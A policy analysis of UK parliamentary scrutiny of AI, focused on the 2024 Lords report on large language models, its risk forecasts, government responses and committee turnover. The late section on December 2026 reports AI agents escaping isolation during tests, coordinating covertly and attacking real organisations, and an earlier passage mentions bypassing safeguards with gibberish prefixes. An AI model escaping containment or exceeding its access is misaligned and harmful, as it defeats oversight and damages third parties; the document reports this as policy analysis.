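*A Recipe for Impact* (Geddes, Dommett and Prosser, 2018) describes the focus group, a workshop held in June 2016, in more detail. The two papers therefore share some of their evidence. Four of the eight participants worked for select committees, three for Parliament's libraries and one for POST. Eight people are too few to represent all of Parliament's staff, but their comments on new research are relevant to AI. A committee clerk found emerging findings interesting but "not yet factual enough" to use, and a librarian said they relied on data that had matured enough for people to agree on it.

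Much of the evidence on severe AI risk is new and disputed. Staff who wait for experts to agree will tend to report settled topics, such as bias in existing systems, and leave out warnings about models still in development. An adviser who works in the field can tell them which newer findings deserve attention now.

### One adviser and three staff

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, was the only specialist adviser to the Lords inquiry into large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to produce and process language. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report on the inquiry, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), names three staff: Daniel Schlappa (clerk), David Stoker (policy analyst) and Rita Cohen (operations officer).

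The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence. A Commons official had told Geddes that 500 or 600 pages was a lot for one person to analyse. Stoker was the only one of the three with a job title that suggests research. Schlappa may have shared the reading, and Wooldridge could advise on it, but the team was small for a subject that ranged from copyright to catastrophic risk.

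Wooldridge's declared interests included advisory work for a start-up and an insurer. The most important was his post as director of foundational AI research at the Alan Turing Institute, because the institute also gave evidence to the inquiry. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, appeared at the first hearing, and its head of AI governance, Florian Ostmann, appeared at a later one. The committee also used the institute's written submission to define its basic terms.

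To deal with the conflict, Wooldridge agreed with the institute that he would not disclose information about the inquiry and would avoid policy work on its core topics until it ended. The committee recorded that his advice was mainly technical. These precautions guarded against leaks and divided loyalties, but they did not remove the opinions he had formed over a long career. A committee would struggle to find a useful adviser who had no such opinions.

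Technical advice on AI risk also involves judgement. Whether AI could threaten human life worldwide within ten years depends partly on what models will be able to do by then. Members who aren't computer scientists would naturally ask the computer scientist advising them.

The report concluded that concerns about existential risk were exaggerated. Wooldridge, the adviser, gave the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures on AI in 2023 and has written about AI for general readers, so his published opinions can be compared with that conclusion. Even if they match, he may not have influenced the report. Members may have appointed him because they already tended to agree with him, or he and they may have heard the same witnesses and reached the same view independently. Tracing his influence would require drafts with his comments on them, or members willing to say what changed their minds.

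Formally, an adviser can suggest witnesses and questions, correct mistakes and propose wording, but has no vote. The committee's 13 members were free to ignore their adviser, and they were responsible for every sentence they approved.

### Can one adviser narrow an inquiry?

Some MPs think advisers have too much influence. POST's *Role of Research in UK Parliament* (2017) followed two select committees and two committees that examined bills. One MP on the Commons local government committee said specialist advisers were the main way research reached members. He thought one adviser had shaped the research to support a personal view and had tried to influence the conclusions. Another MP complained that the adviser dealt mainly with the clerk, and that staff then wrote questions for members to read out, leaving members no chance to follow their own interests. A staff member described an adviser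 writing an inquiry proposal after talking to the chair.

An adviser who writes the proposal has far more influence than one who joins after the questions are settled. Staff told the same researchers that evidence matters most at the start of an inquiry, before members have set its scope.

The complaints come from two MPs on one committee, and other members praised their advisers. Members of the Lords committee in the study, which dealt with the built environment, had more direct contact with the adviser, and a peer called advisers "vital to any committee". A member who can question the adviser can more easily notice a bias than one who only sees the briefing.

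The usual reply to this criticism is that witnesses and members will correct a one-sided adviser. The LLM inquiry offers some support for this. Its witnesses included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor well known for warning that people could lose control of advanced AI, and Ian Hogarth, who then chaired the government taskforce that became AISI. Others came from Meta, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Hugging Face. Members therefore heard the case for taking severe risk seriously from people who could argue it well, whatever Wooldridge thought about it.

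Advisers and staff help to choose the witnesses. During his 14 weeks with a committee, Geddes rarely saw members other than the chair suggest many names. Staff found witnesses through colleagues, advisers and word of mouth. One clerk described asking academics at one university whom they rated, then asking those people the same question. If the first academics asked think a line of research is foolish, staff may never hear about the people who do it.

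Parliament's Knowledge Exchange Unit, which connects researchers with Parliament, admitted in LSE's *Strength in diversity* (2020) that the Russell Group, an association of large research universities, dominates academic engagement with select committees. The unit has tried to widen the pool by inviting researchers to put themselves forward. By 2020 its database held about 5,000 experts, but someone still has to choose which of them to contact.

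Members can correct an adviser only if they notice that a view is missing. The two members in the charities inquiry did notice, and asked for more witnesses from the right. The 13 peers on the LLM inquiry declared interests including orchestras, film-making, telecoms and greyhound racing, but none declared work in AI research. They could tell when a witness was evasive, and could ask for someone who disagreed, but it would have been much harder for them to notice that nobody had mentioned a particular kind of dangerous capability.

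A second adviser with a different view of the risks would help with this. The culture committee sought up to two advisers in 2026, and the local government committee had drawn its advisers from universities, a professional association and local government. At the Lords' standard rate, another 30 days of expert advice would cost less than a quarter of a specialist's starting salary.

### After the report

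The committee published the LLM inquiry's evidence online and lodged it with the Parliamentary Archives. Footnotes in the report link its claims to numbered questions and submissions, so a clerk who has never met the witnesses can find what Russell told the peers about risk.

The working papers are harder to obtain. Briefings for hearings contain suggested questions and the staff's interpretation of each witness's views. They normally stay private, as do an adviser's comments on a draft. A newcomer who wanted to know which arguments Wooldridge considered weak would have to ask him or the staff. To ask the staff, they would first need to find out where Schlappa, Stoker and Cohen were working.

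Wooldridge's restrictions on policy work ended with the inquiry, and he no longer had a regular reason to talk to the committee. The report came out on 2 February 2024, and Parliament dissolved for the general election at the end of May. Even if his appointment had stayed open for the rest of the Parliament, as under the old Commons practice, he would have remained available for less than four months.

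Some committees do go back to their advisers. Many of the local government committee's advisers had worked on its earlier inquiries, and it invited past and present advisers to a private seminar when it was preparing a report on its legacy. The seminar took little more than a morning and gave members a chance to hear things that had never been in a published report.

Former advisers can also come back as witnesses. In October 2025 the Procedure Committee (2025) questioned three academics, including Geddes and Meg Russell of University College London, about how MPs elect the chairs of select committees. Russell had been specialist adviser to the committee that proposed those elections, which began in 2010. The MPs may well have invited her for that reason, but Russell herself brought up her earlier role, when the chair asked the witnesses to introduce themselves.

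## What did the House of Lords conclude about large language models, and how has it held up?

In February 2024 a House of Lords committee told ministers that large language models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe within three years, and that fears for humanity's survival were exaggerated. It also asked for compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models. The three years run out in February 2027. By December 2026 no catastrophe had happened, but AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into real organisations, and the compulsory tests still did not exist.

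The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began its inquiry in July 2023, seven months after the launch of ChatGPT. It drew on 41 witnesses and 900 pages of evidence to examine how LLMs would probably develop over three years and what the country should do in that time. Of the report's 259 paragraphs, 61 are about risk. Much of the rest covers copyright, competition, thinly staffed regulators and the danger that big companies will shape the rules in their own favour.

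### What the committee expected by 2027

The committee expected models to become larger and more capable. Developers had increased the computing power they used for training by a factor of 55 million in ten years. One witness, Ian Hogarth, thought the next ten years could bring up to another millionfold increase. The LLMs of 2023 made things up, repeated private data and struggled with tasks that took several steps. The committee thought it highly likely that developers would make some progress on such faults within three years.

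It also expected developers to connect models to the internet, email and business software, and to release many more open models, which anyone can download and adapt. It thought open models were unlikely to outclass the best closed ones.

The committee was less sure about sudden leaps in ability. It thought they were a "realistic possibility" but hard to forecast, because adding computing power and data does not improve problem-solving at a predictable rate. AI might also take over some of the work of building AI, which would speed up development and leave fewer people involved.

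### How it graded the risks

Researchers used so many terms for AI risk that the committee borrowed a scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies that could hit the country.

| Level, worst first | Cost in pounds | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |
| Significant | Billions | Up to 1,000 | Up to 2,000 |
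| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | Up to 200 | Up to 400 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | Up to 40 | Up to 80 |
| Minor | Millions | Up to 8 | Up to 17 |

The scale measures damage, not probability. The 2017 WannaCry cyber attack hit 30 per cent of NHS trusts and cost £92 million, so on cost alone it would count as "limited". The committee described its use of the scale as approximate.

The committee identified the most immediate security risks as cyber attacks, terrorism, synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and disinformation, and expected them to do minor to moderate damage over the following three years. In each case it thought LLMs would mainly make existing crimes easier and cheaper. Lyric Jain, who runs a company that counters disinformation, estimated that Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election had cost at least $10 million and that a private individual could now produce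 comparable material for $1,000.

The committee described three ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A model could help someone make and release a biological or chemical weapon, though they would still need some expertise, materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory. AI agents could attack computer systems with little human direction, paying for what they needed and improving themselves as they went. A model built into the power or water supply could also fail suddenly, and engineers might struggle to repair it because nobody fully understands how LLMs reach their answers.

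Existential risk, a global threat to human life, was beyond the top of the scale. In the scenario the committee described, governments and companies hand more and more control to highly intelligent systems to gain an advantage over rivals, until people can no longer take it back. The systems might also pursue goals that conflict with human welfare.

The committee concluded that catastrophic harm was "not likely within three years", but that nobody could rule it out. It found that existential risks were "almost certain" not to materialise within three years and "highly likely" not to within ten. In the chapter on risk, the committee also hopes that concern about existential risks will decline. In the executive summary, it more bluntly calls the concern exaggerated.

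The committee also thought the government had "pivoted too far" towards a narrow view of AI safety and should pay more attention to commercial opportunities and immediate risks. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, warned against missing out because of "far-off and improbable risks", in a launch statement that the law firm Burges Salmon reproduced.

### The evidence for and against

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, told the committee that the nuclear industry has to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and that LLM developers could not do the same. People could get round a model's safeguards by putting unintelligible text in front of a harmful question. He wanted developers to design systems to be safe from the start instead of adding protections to finished ones.

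John McDermid, who studies safety-critical systems at the University of York, made a similar point using aviation as an example. Aviation engineers design software so that they can find faults quickly, and they traced the bug behind a 2014 failure in UK air traffic control within 45 minutes. He didn't believe anyone could yet analyse an LLM in this way.

Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, confirmed that there were no agreed warning signs for an AI catastrophe, although there were for pandemics. She said AISI would work on describing what might go wrong and how to measure it.

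Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at Cohere, a company that develops LLMs, did not see a strong existential risk from them. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute said that existing models' abilities were "meaningfully different" from those an existential threat would need. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, was among those who thought discussion of existential risk distracted people from more limited and immediate risks. Cohere and Andreessen Horowitz both had money at stake, and the committee recognised that some organisations might have an interest in playing risks up or down.

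Russell agreed with the optimists on one point, that LLMs did not lead directly to superintelligence. His reason was that they could not make and carry out long-term plans, but he couldn't say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix that.

This evidence supports the three-year conclusion on existential risk much better than the ten-year one. Witnesses on both sides thought existing systems lacked abilities they would need to threaten humanity, and three years is a short time to acquire them all. For the longer period, the closest figure the committee cited came from surveys that put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10 per cent. That figure doesn't cover whether people would lose control of such AI, so the ten-year conclusion was largely the members' own judgement.

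The wording makes that verdict harder to interpret. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80 to 90 per cent. If the committee meant the same, it was leaving a 10 to 20 per cent chance that existential risks would materialise by 2034. Few people would say that concern about a chance that large is exaggerated. But in the same paragraph the committee also calls the likelihood a "remote chance", which analysts use for 5 per cent or less. The members may have chosen these phrases without specific probabilities in mind.

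### What became of the safety advice

The committee made four requests that bear directly on severe risk. It wanted AISI to publish warning indicators for catastrophe "as an immediate priority", and the government to publish a register of AI risks. It also wanted mandatory tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, along with powers to stop a release or recall a model.

| Request, February 2024 | Government response, May 2024 | Lords debate, November 2024 | Late 2026 |
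|---|---|---|---|
| Warning indicators | Describes AISI's testing but offers no indicators | Stowell asks again; the minister does not address them | MPs say the UK still has no defined risk thresholds |
| Public risk register | A register exists inside government; no promise to publish it | Stowell welcomes progress; still no promise | No public version known |
| Mandatory safety tests | Binding measures needed "ultimately" | Minister promises a bill but defends voluntary testing | No legal duty; ministers have proposed inspection powers |
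| Powers to suspend or recall models | No commitment | The minister does not address them | Government rejects a "kill switch"; MPs ask for a power to stop unsafe systems |

The government took three months to reply instead of the usual two, publishing its *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024) on 2 May 2024, according to Parliament's record. In the covering letter, the science secretary, Donelan (2024), welcomed the committee's support for the government's overall approach.

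The response said AISI would test models for dangerous uses, loss of control and harm to society. These tests are valuable, but they are not the warning indicators the committee had asked for, because officials still need to decide in advance which results should alarm them.

The register was further along. The Central AI Risk Function, a team in DSIT, was running one that covered both immediate and catastrophic risks, and was working to keep it consistent with the government's national security risk assessment, as the committee had asked. But the committee had also complained that, without a published framework, people outside government could not judge how serious the problems were or which should come first, and a private register does not fix that. Some of it may need to stay secret, but the National Risk Register is itself a public version of a classified assessment, so the government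 already knows how to publish such material safely.

The committee argued that tests should be mandatory because the executives who make voluntary agreements with ministers can leave suddenly, as the recent upheaval at OpenAI had shown. The UK also had no testing agreements with Chinese companies and no clear power to make a developer withdraw a dangerous model. In her response, Donelan accepted that the government would eventually need some binding measures and promised an update by the end of the year.

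The committee also thought it was too early for extensive legislation aimed solely at LLMs, and the government readily agreed. That view is compatible with tests for a few models, which would need only a narrow law, but a minister in no hurry to legislate could quote the committee in support of doing nothing yet.

Stowell (2024) replied on the day the response came out, addressing copyright first and at greatest length. She welcomed the government's work on safety tests and promised to keep it under "close review", but did not mention warning indicators or the register. Yet the inquiry's public summary, UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future*, had called for action on the missing indicators as a priority.

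In a further letter, Donelan (2024) explained that AISI was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. Parliament published the letter on 23 May, about a week before dissolving for the election.

### The debate of November 2024

Peers debated the report on 21 November 2024, almost ten months after it was published, when a different party was in government. Half of the 12 speakers had served on the inquiry, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Lord Knight, who joined the committee after the inquiry, said most members of the House left technology to a small group of "usual suspects".

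Stowell told the House that the committee's overall assessment "looks sound". She noted that models were becoming better at working autonomously, and said this made early warning indicators particularly important. She wanted mandatory tests for only the largest and riskiest models.

Lord Strasburger disagreed with the committee about existential risk. He pointed out that it had given the subject only seven paragraphs, and that a promise of safety for three years offered little reassurance about the years after. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel prize-winning AI researcher, had warned him in person that people could lose control of the technology. Strasburger argued that even a small chance of extinction justified large sacrifices to prevent it, because it could not be undone.

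Lord Griffiths, a member of the inquiry, was uneasy too. He recalled that Michael Wooldridge, the specialist adviser, had urged the committee at the outset not to dwell on the negatives, and Lord Griffiths said he had objected. His account cannot show how far this advice affected the committee's conclusions.

Lord Vallance, the science minister, told Strasburger and Griffiths that experts hotly disputed the existential threat. He quoted Yann LeCun of Meta, who thought such fears ridiculous, and Hinton, who disagreed. He said the Central AI Risk Function would have to consider whether and how soon AI could cause harm autonomously.

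Vallance promised a law that would bind the few companies developing the most advanced models and give AISI a statutory basis. But he said the voluntary approach to safety testing was the correct one, rather than mandatory tests. Under it, big companies had agreed to work with AISI, which that week had published a report on its pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. This was a fair defence of voluntary testing while companies cooperate, but the committee had been worried about what would happen when they stopped.

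In January 2025 ministers told the Commons science committee that AI needed its own legislation and that they would consult on it "shortly", according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Mondaq reports that there was still no bill by September 2026, and peers were complaining about the delay.

Ministers then turned to a cyber security bill already before Parliament. In October 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, announced amendments on loss of control and on reporting serious incidents and near misses (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with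 consultation and more detailed rules to follow.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause that would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If the clause becomes law, it will be the closest Parliament has come to what the peers recommended in 2024, though a power to test is weaker than a rule that companies must pass a test before release.

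The government was less willing to take a power to switch AI off. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and, if necessary, data centres. Ministers rejected the idea of a kill switch. A kill switch would be of limited use against a model running abroad, but so would the recalls and takedown notices that the committee proposed.

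### The forecast in December 2026

AI agents have made much of what the committee wrote about hacking out of date. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, had told the committee that LLMs made attackers more efficient but did not transform what they could do. The committee wrote that agents capable of sophisticated attacks with little human direction did not seem to exist yet, but that it could not rule out a sudden advance.

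The leap came within those three years. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days before anyone noticed, and 700 of the agents carried out an attack, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The company said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the models with internet access, Mondaq reports.

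The committee deserves some credit for describing agents of roughly this kind two and a half years earlier as a possible cause of catastrophe, although it did not list them among the immediate risks. It was also right that models would get better at long tasks, which they had to do before they could take part in attacks lasting days. The planning in those attacks was still far short of what Russell thought a system would need to overcome human resistance, but the gap had narrowed.

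The prediction about open models has also held up. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describe Chinese developers producing more and more models that are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control after release.

The peers' doubts about voluntary agreements now look better founded, for a reason they did not foresee. They worried about countries such as China and assumed that the UK could rely on goodwill in the United States. But for a time in 2026, the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the US from accessing frontier models. The companies' promises could not help during the block, and a British law might not have helped much either. Narayan announced in October that AISI had resumed testing the models.

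The agents' escape in July also exposed a gap in the committee's proposal for tests before release, because it happened during a developer's own tests, before any regulator would have seen the results. *Guardrails for growth* therefore asks for controls on training, internal use and containment. The regulator it proposes could pause dangerous training, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

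The committee hoped that concern about existential risk would decline, but it has not. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham in September 2026 to support a ban on superintelligence, and that the government said this was not the right approach. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Neither shows that the committee was wrong about the danger, because the signatories are a small minority of Parliament and Hubinger was giving a personal estimate. But concern has spread to people with access to unreleased models, and it is harder to call it a distraction when ministers are drafting amendments about loss of control.

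The ten-year verdict remains open until 2034. The forecast about catastrophe has two months left to run. No catastrophe has happened in the UK so far, but even if none happens by the end of February, that will only modestly support the committee's judgement. "Not likely" could mean a chance of one in three or one in a hundred, and a single period without a catastrophe is consistent with both. The near misses of 2026 may be more informative, because they show which conditions for a catastrophe already exist.

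Anyone checking the forecast will also have to decide what counts as a catastrophe. One paragraph of the report defines it as more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" damage above £10 billion, but the forecast refers to thousands of deaths and tens of billions in damage. A cyber attack that cost £15 billion and killed nobody would meet the definition, yet the committee could still say its forecast had been correct.

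### Whose job is it to look again?

No one in Parliament has the job of revisiting the forecast. The government had to answer the report only once, and has done so. Stowell promised close review but did not set a date or name anyone to carry it out. UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the official list of papers, gives the end of the inquiry as 21 November 2024, the day of the debate. In May 2026 it showed no later follow-up.

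The Lords committee could return to the subject whenever its members chose, since its remit includes digital matters. The Commons business committee, which has begun a long-term inquiry into AI, could also take it up. But that inquiry is about what the government should do next, and its stated aims do not include checking what peers predicted in 2024.

The officials with the most reason to keep watch worked in DSIT's Central AI Risk Function, where their job was to advise ministers. DSIT has since been abolished. Saran (2026) reports in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* that peers used an urgent question in July 2026 to press the government about its plans for AI and science after the abolition. Parliament's record of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report lists DSIT as the department responsible for responding to it.

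The inquiry's staff had begun to leave by the time of the debate. Stowell told the House that Daniel Schlappa, the clerk, had left that week for the Intelligence and Security Committee after three years. What he learned about AI may be useful there, but the peers who had relied on him would no longer be able to draw on it.

Individual peers have continued some of the work. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, pointed out in the 2024 debate that developers were already shifting attention from ever larger training runs to how models reason when they answer a question. In autumn 2026 he proposed three amendments to the cyber security bill on statutory powers for AISI, almost two years after Vallance promised to put the institute on a statutory footing.

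## What carries AI knowledge across elections and changes of committee membership?

By March 2026, the two parliamentary committees that had examined AI most closely in 2023 and 2024 had no members left from that time. In the Commons, a general election and the appointments that followed replaced them all at once. Peers don't face elections, but the Lords limits how long they can sit on one committee, and those who had studied large language models left over about two years. But the Lords has a better chance of using what its members learned, because most peers who leave a committee stay in the House, where colleagues can ask for their help.

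### The Commons starts again

The Commons science committee began its inquiry into the governance of AI in October 2022, the month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2023), set out 12 challenges for policymakers, starting with bias and ending with the possibility that AI could threaten human life. The committee wanted a short AI bill in the next King's Speech, the government's list of planned laws.

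The committee published its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), on 28 May 2024, during the election campaign. Members went back to all 12 challenges and proposed an answer to each. They advised the government to concentrate mainly on present problems without ignoring existential risk. They were less insistent about a bill, saying the next government should be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments and regulators' existing powers proved too weak. They had tried to make the report "futureproof". Parliament dissolved two days after publication, as the publishers' association PPA noted in *New report*, and the committee ceased to exist.

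Ten of the 11 MPs named in the interim report were still on the committee for the final one, so they could revisit their earlier list knowing why each item was on it. But only two of the four committee specialists named in the interim report, Joshua Pike and Ben Shave, were still on the staff nine months later. Faten Hussein was the clerk for both reports.

None of the 11 MPs joined the new committee after the election. Seven had stood down or lost their seats. The other four, all Labour, returned to the Commons, so departures from Parliament only partly explain the complete turnover. A party that has just won power needs many of its experienced MPs as ministers and whips, who have to stay off select committees.

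More members had returned to the committee after earlier elections. Stephen Metcalfe, Carol Monaghan and Graham Stringer sat on it both in the 2017–19 Parliament and in 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Science, Innovation and Technology Select Committee*.

The new committee took almost five months to form. UK Parliament's entries for *Chi Onwurah* and *George Freeman* show that she became chair on 11 September 2024 and he joined as a member on 21 October. Onwurah had shadowed the science brief for 11 of Labour's 14 years in opposition, but Keir Starmer did not make her a minister, as Times Higher Education's *Spurned ex-shadow minister takes science select committee role* (2024) reports. Because he passed her over, the Commons recovered some expertise, but it was in science policy generally, and she had not sat through the old committee's hearings on AI.

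The routine of government responses to committee reports did survive the election. In January 2025 the new committee published the government's response to its predecessor's report, in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). The ministers who responded had been in opposition when the previous committee wrote the report.

Onwurah's committee did not have to pursue the answers. She named the link between science, innovation and growth as her first priority in her candidate statement, which appears in UK Parliament's *Nominations open for Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Chair*. The committee has questioned witnesses about AI since then, but it covers all of science. In June 2026 it was due to discuss neuroscience and digital childhoods, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee*.

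Membership also changed between elections. By November 2025, three of the 11 seats had changed hands, one of them twice. In that seat, Jon Pearce replaced Josh Simons after less than two months, and Daniel Zeichner replaced Pearce the following October. Such short terms would have left an MP little time to learn who the main witnesses were.

Some people who leave take their knowledge into government. Liz Kendall joined the Commons science committee in 2018 and was science secretary by January 2026. Patrick Vallance told the committee in May 2023 that the abilities of large generative models had surprised even people close to the field. Eighteen months later he was science minister, answering peers' questions about the dangers. In such cases the knowledge stays in Westminster but is no longer available to the MPs who scrutinise the government.

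### How the Lords rotates its members

Most peers sit for life unless they choose to retire, but bishops leave when they give up their posts in the Church. Lords committees end at a dissolution, as Commons committees do, but the peers can still serve on the new ones.

Under the Lords' rotation rule, set out in UK Parliament's guide to procedure in the House, a member who has served on a committee for three successive calendar years must leave it and cannot return for the next two. Chairs can stay longer if needed to complete three years in the chair. Every January the Committee of Selection, a group of peers, proposes replacements. It can adjust the rule in particular cases.

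The rule dates from 1971, when backbenchers complained that peers who got onto a committee tended to stay there for life. A working group wanted an "infusion of new blood" so that newer and younger members would have a say. David Beamish, formerly the most senior official in the Lords, gives the history in *New blood for Select Committees?* (2023). The rule first applied to committees that dealt mostly with internal matters and technical aspects of legislation. The House extended it to its European committee from 1974, and later to others that investigate policy. It now also limits how long a peer can spend learning about AI on these committees.

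Peers argued about the effects of committee turnover in January 2023, when seven of the 11 members of the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee had to leave together. That committee examines the detailed regulations ministers make under existing laws. Its departing chair, Lord Hodgson, complained that one member would leave the next year, three the year after, and then seven again. Hansard (2023) records that six committees were due to lose at least half their Lords members that month.

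Hodgson accepted that committees need new members, but he objected to losing so many existing members at once, because a committee needs enough people who remember what happened before. He compared newcomers to batsmen who need time to play themselves in. Someone on the Committee of Selection had suggested to him that the staff held this memory. Hodgson replied that staff provide the facts, but members have to interpret them.

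Lord Gardiner, the Senior Deputy Speaker, defended the rotation in the 2023 debate. He said that six new members had joined the same committee in 2019, when he was an environment minister, and that its scrutiny had stayed strong and given his department a lot of work. Colleagues from the department agreed when he checked with them the night before the debate. A minister is well placed to notice when scrutiny weakens, but Gardiner was also defending a system he helped to run. He added that five officials would provide continuity. Hodgson withdrew his amendment.

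The House can be more flexible when it thinks experience matters. In December 2025, Gardiner proposed letting peers serve for up to six years on the Conduct Committee, which deals with members' behaviour (Hansard, *Procedure and Privileges Committee*, 2025).

### Six Lords reports on AI

The Lords published six reports devoted largely to AI between 2018 and March 2026, including one follow-up.

| Published | Report | Chair | Subject | Connection to earlier work |
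|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (HL Paper 100) | Lord Clement-Jones | Economic, ethical and social effects of AI | First of the six |
| December 2020 | *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* (HL Paper 196) | Lord McFall | What the government had done since 2018 | Five members of the 2018 committee took part |
| December 2023 | *Proceed with Caution* (HL Paper 16) | Lord Lisvane | AI in weapon systems | Clement-Jones was a member |
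| February 2024 | *Large language models and generative AI* (HL Paper 54) | Baroness Stowell | Likely development of LLMs over three years | Cited the 2018 report; no members in common |
| Early 2025 | *AI and creative technology scaleups* (HL Paper 71) | Baroness Stowell | Why promising British firms fail to grow or move abroad | Drew heavily on the LLM inquiry |
| March 2026 | *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (HL Paper 267) | Baroness Keeley | Use of creative work to train AI | Cited the LLM report's chapter on copyright |

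The House of Lords appoints a special inquiry committee for a single task, and the committee ceases to exist once it has reported. Committees of this kind wrote the reports of 2018 and 2023. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence produced *AI in the UK* (2018) after what Clement-Jones, in Hansard (2018), called an intensive nine months. After that, nobody had a committee through which to ask ministers what they had done about the report.

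The Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's other committees, returned to the subject two years later, writing to the minister in February 2020 and holding a hearing in October. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) lists seven of its own members together with Clement-Jones and four others from the 2018 committee. All five had kept their seats through the general election in between, and they could question witnesses knowing what the government had said the first time. One of the witnesses was Michael Wooldridge, who would advise the LLM inquiry three years later.

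According to Hansard (2022), the follow-up led to a new report, a government response in February 2021 and a debate in May 2022, which Clement-Jones opened. The debate came more than four years after the original report, and his committee had not existed for most of that time. He went on to serve on Lisvane's committee, and in 2026 he was proposing emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Those eight years of continuity came from his seat for life and his continued interest, not from any committee.

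The LLM inquiry had a weaker connection to the 2018 AI committee's work. None of its 13 members had sat on that committee, and its report mentions the 2018 work in its first footnote, as part of the existing literature that members did not want to repeat. Wooldridge could supply some of the history himself.

Stowell's committee found it much easier to build on its own recent work. She told peers that the inquiry into growing companies "drew so much" on the committee's earlier ones, and singled out those into LLMs, the creative industries and digital markets, according to Hansard's *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2025). The inquiry's report was her last as chair. Her successor inherited the published work, but the committee lost Stowell's knowledge of how it was produced.

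### Nobody left from February 2024

The LLM report (February 2024) lists 13 peers as members of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (March 2026) also lists 13, none of whom is on the earlier list. The clerk and the policy analyst had changed too. Of the 16 members and staff named in the first report, only Rita Cohen, the committee operations officer, is named in the second.

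The break was less sudden than a count on publication day makes it look. The Bishop of Leeds stayed until November 2025, and Baroness Healy and Baroness Wheatcroft until January 2026, so three of the 13 worked on both inquiries. Healy and Wheatcroft attended the last copyright hearing, on 13 January, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026). By the time the committee ordered the report to be printed on 24 February, both had left and four new members had joined, none of whom had been at the January hearing.

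For almost two years after the report, the committee therefore had at least one member who remembered the LLM inquiry. The Commons science committee had nobody left from its AI inquiry when its new members took their seats, less than five months after the final report. The Lords committee did better, but its last member who remembered the evidence on catastrophic risk left six months before AI agents began breaking into real organisations.

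Gardiner's argument that staff ensure continuity was reasonable for a committee with five officials. But the communications committee had three, and the two most involved in the content of its reports had left.

A little of the knowledge was older. Lord Holmes, a member of the 2018 AI committee, was on the communications committee in 2026. The rotation rule had not stopped him from bringing what he knew from one committee to another.

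### Why peers moved from risk to copyright

The committee had good reasons to spend its time on copyright. A government consultation on it drew more than 11,500 responses, and peers fought ministers over it during the passage of the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The resulting Act required the government to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI by 19 March 2026. Keeley's committee published its own report 13 days before that deadline.

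The timing gave the committee a chance to influence a decision that ministers had not yet made. It wanted them to rule out a system in which AI companies could train commercial models on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. In *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), Keeley said in May that she was pleased the government no longer preferred this option. The government had already announced the change in March, and creative industries had campaigned hard for it, so the committee deserves only part of the credit. An inquiry into severe risk that winter might have found ministers much less ready to act.

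Copyright also fits the committee's remit, which covers the media, digital matters and the creative industries. LLMs could fall under "digital", but members had no particular duty to keep monitoring catastrophic risk.

So the committee followed demand and lost knowledge of severe risk along the way, though it could have studied copyright without doing so. It kept its knowledge of copyright because peers kept going back to the subject. By 2026 the committee could cite four of its own earlier reports on copyright, published since 2023, including the copyright chapter of the LLM report. Each inquiry gave new members and staff a reason to read the previous one, and the knowledge survived even when everyone who had gathered it left.

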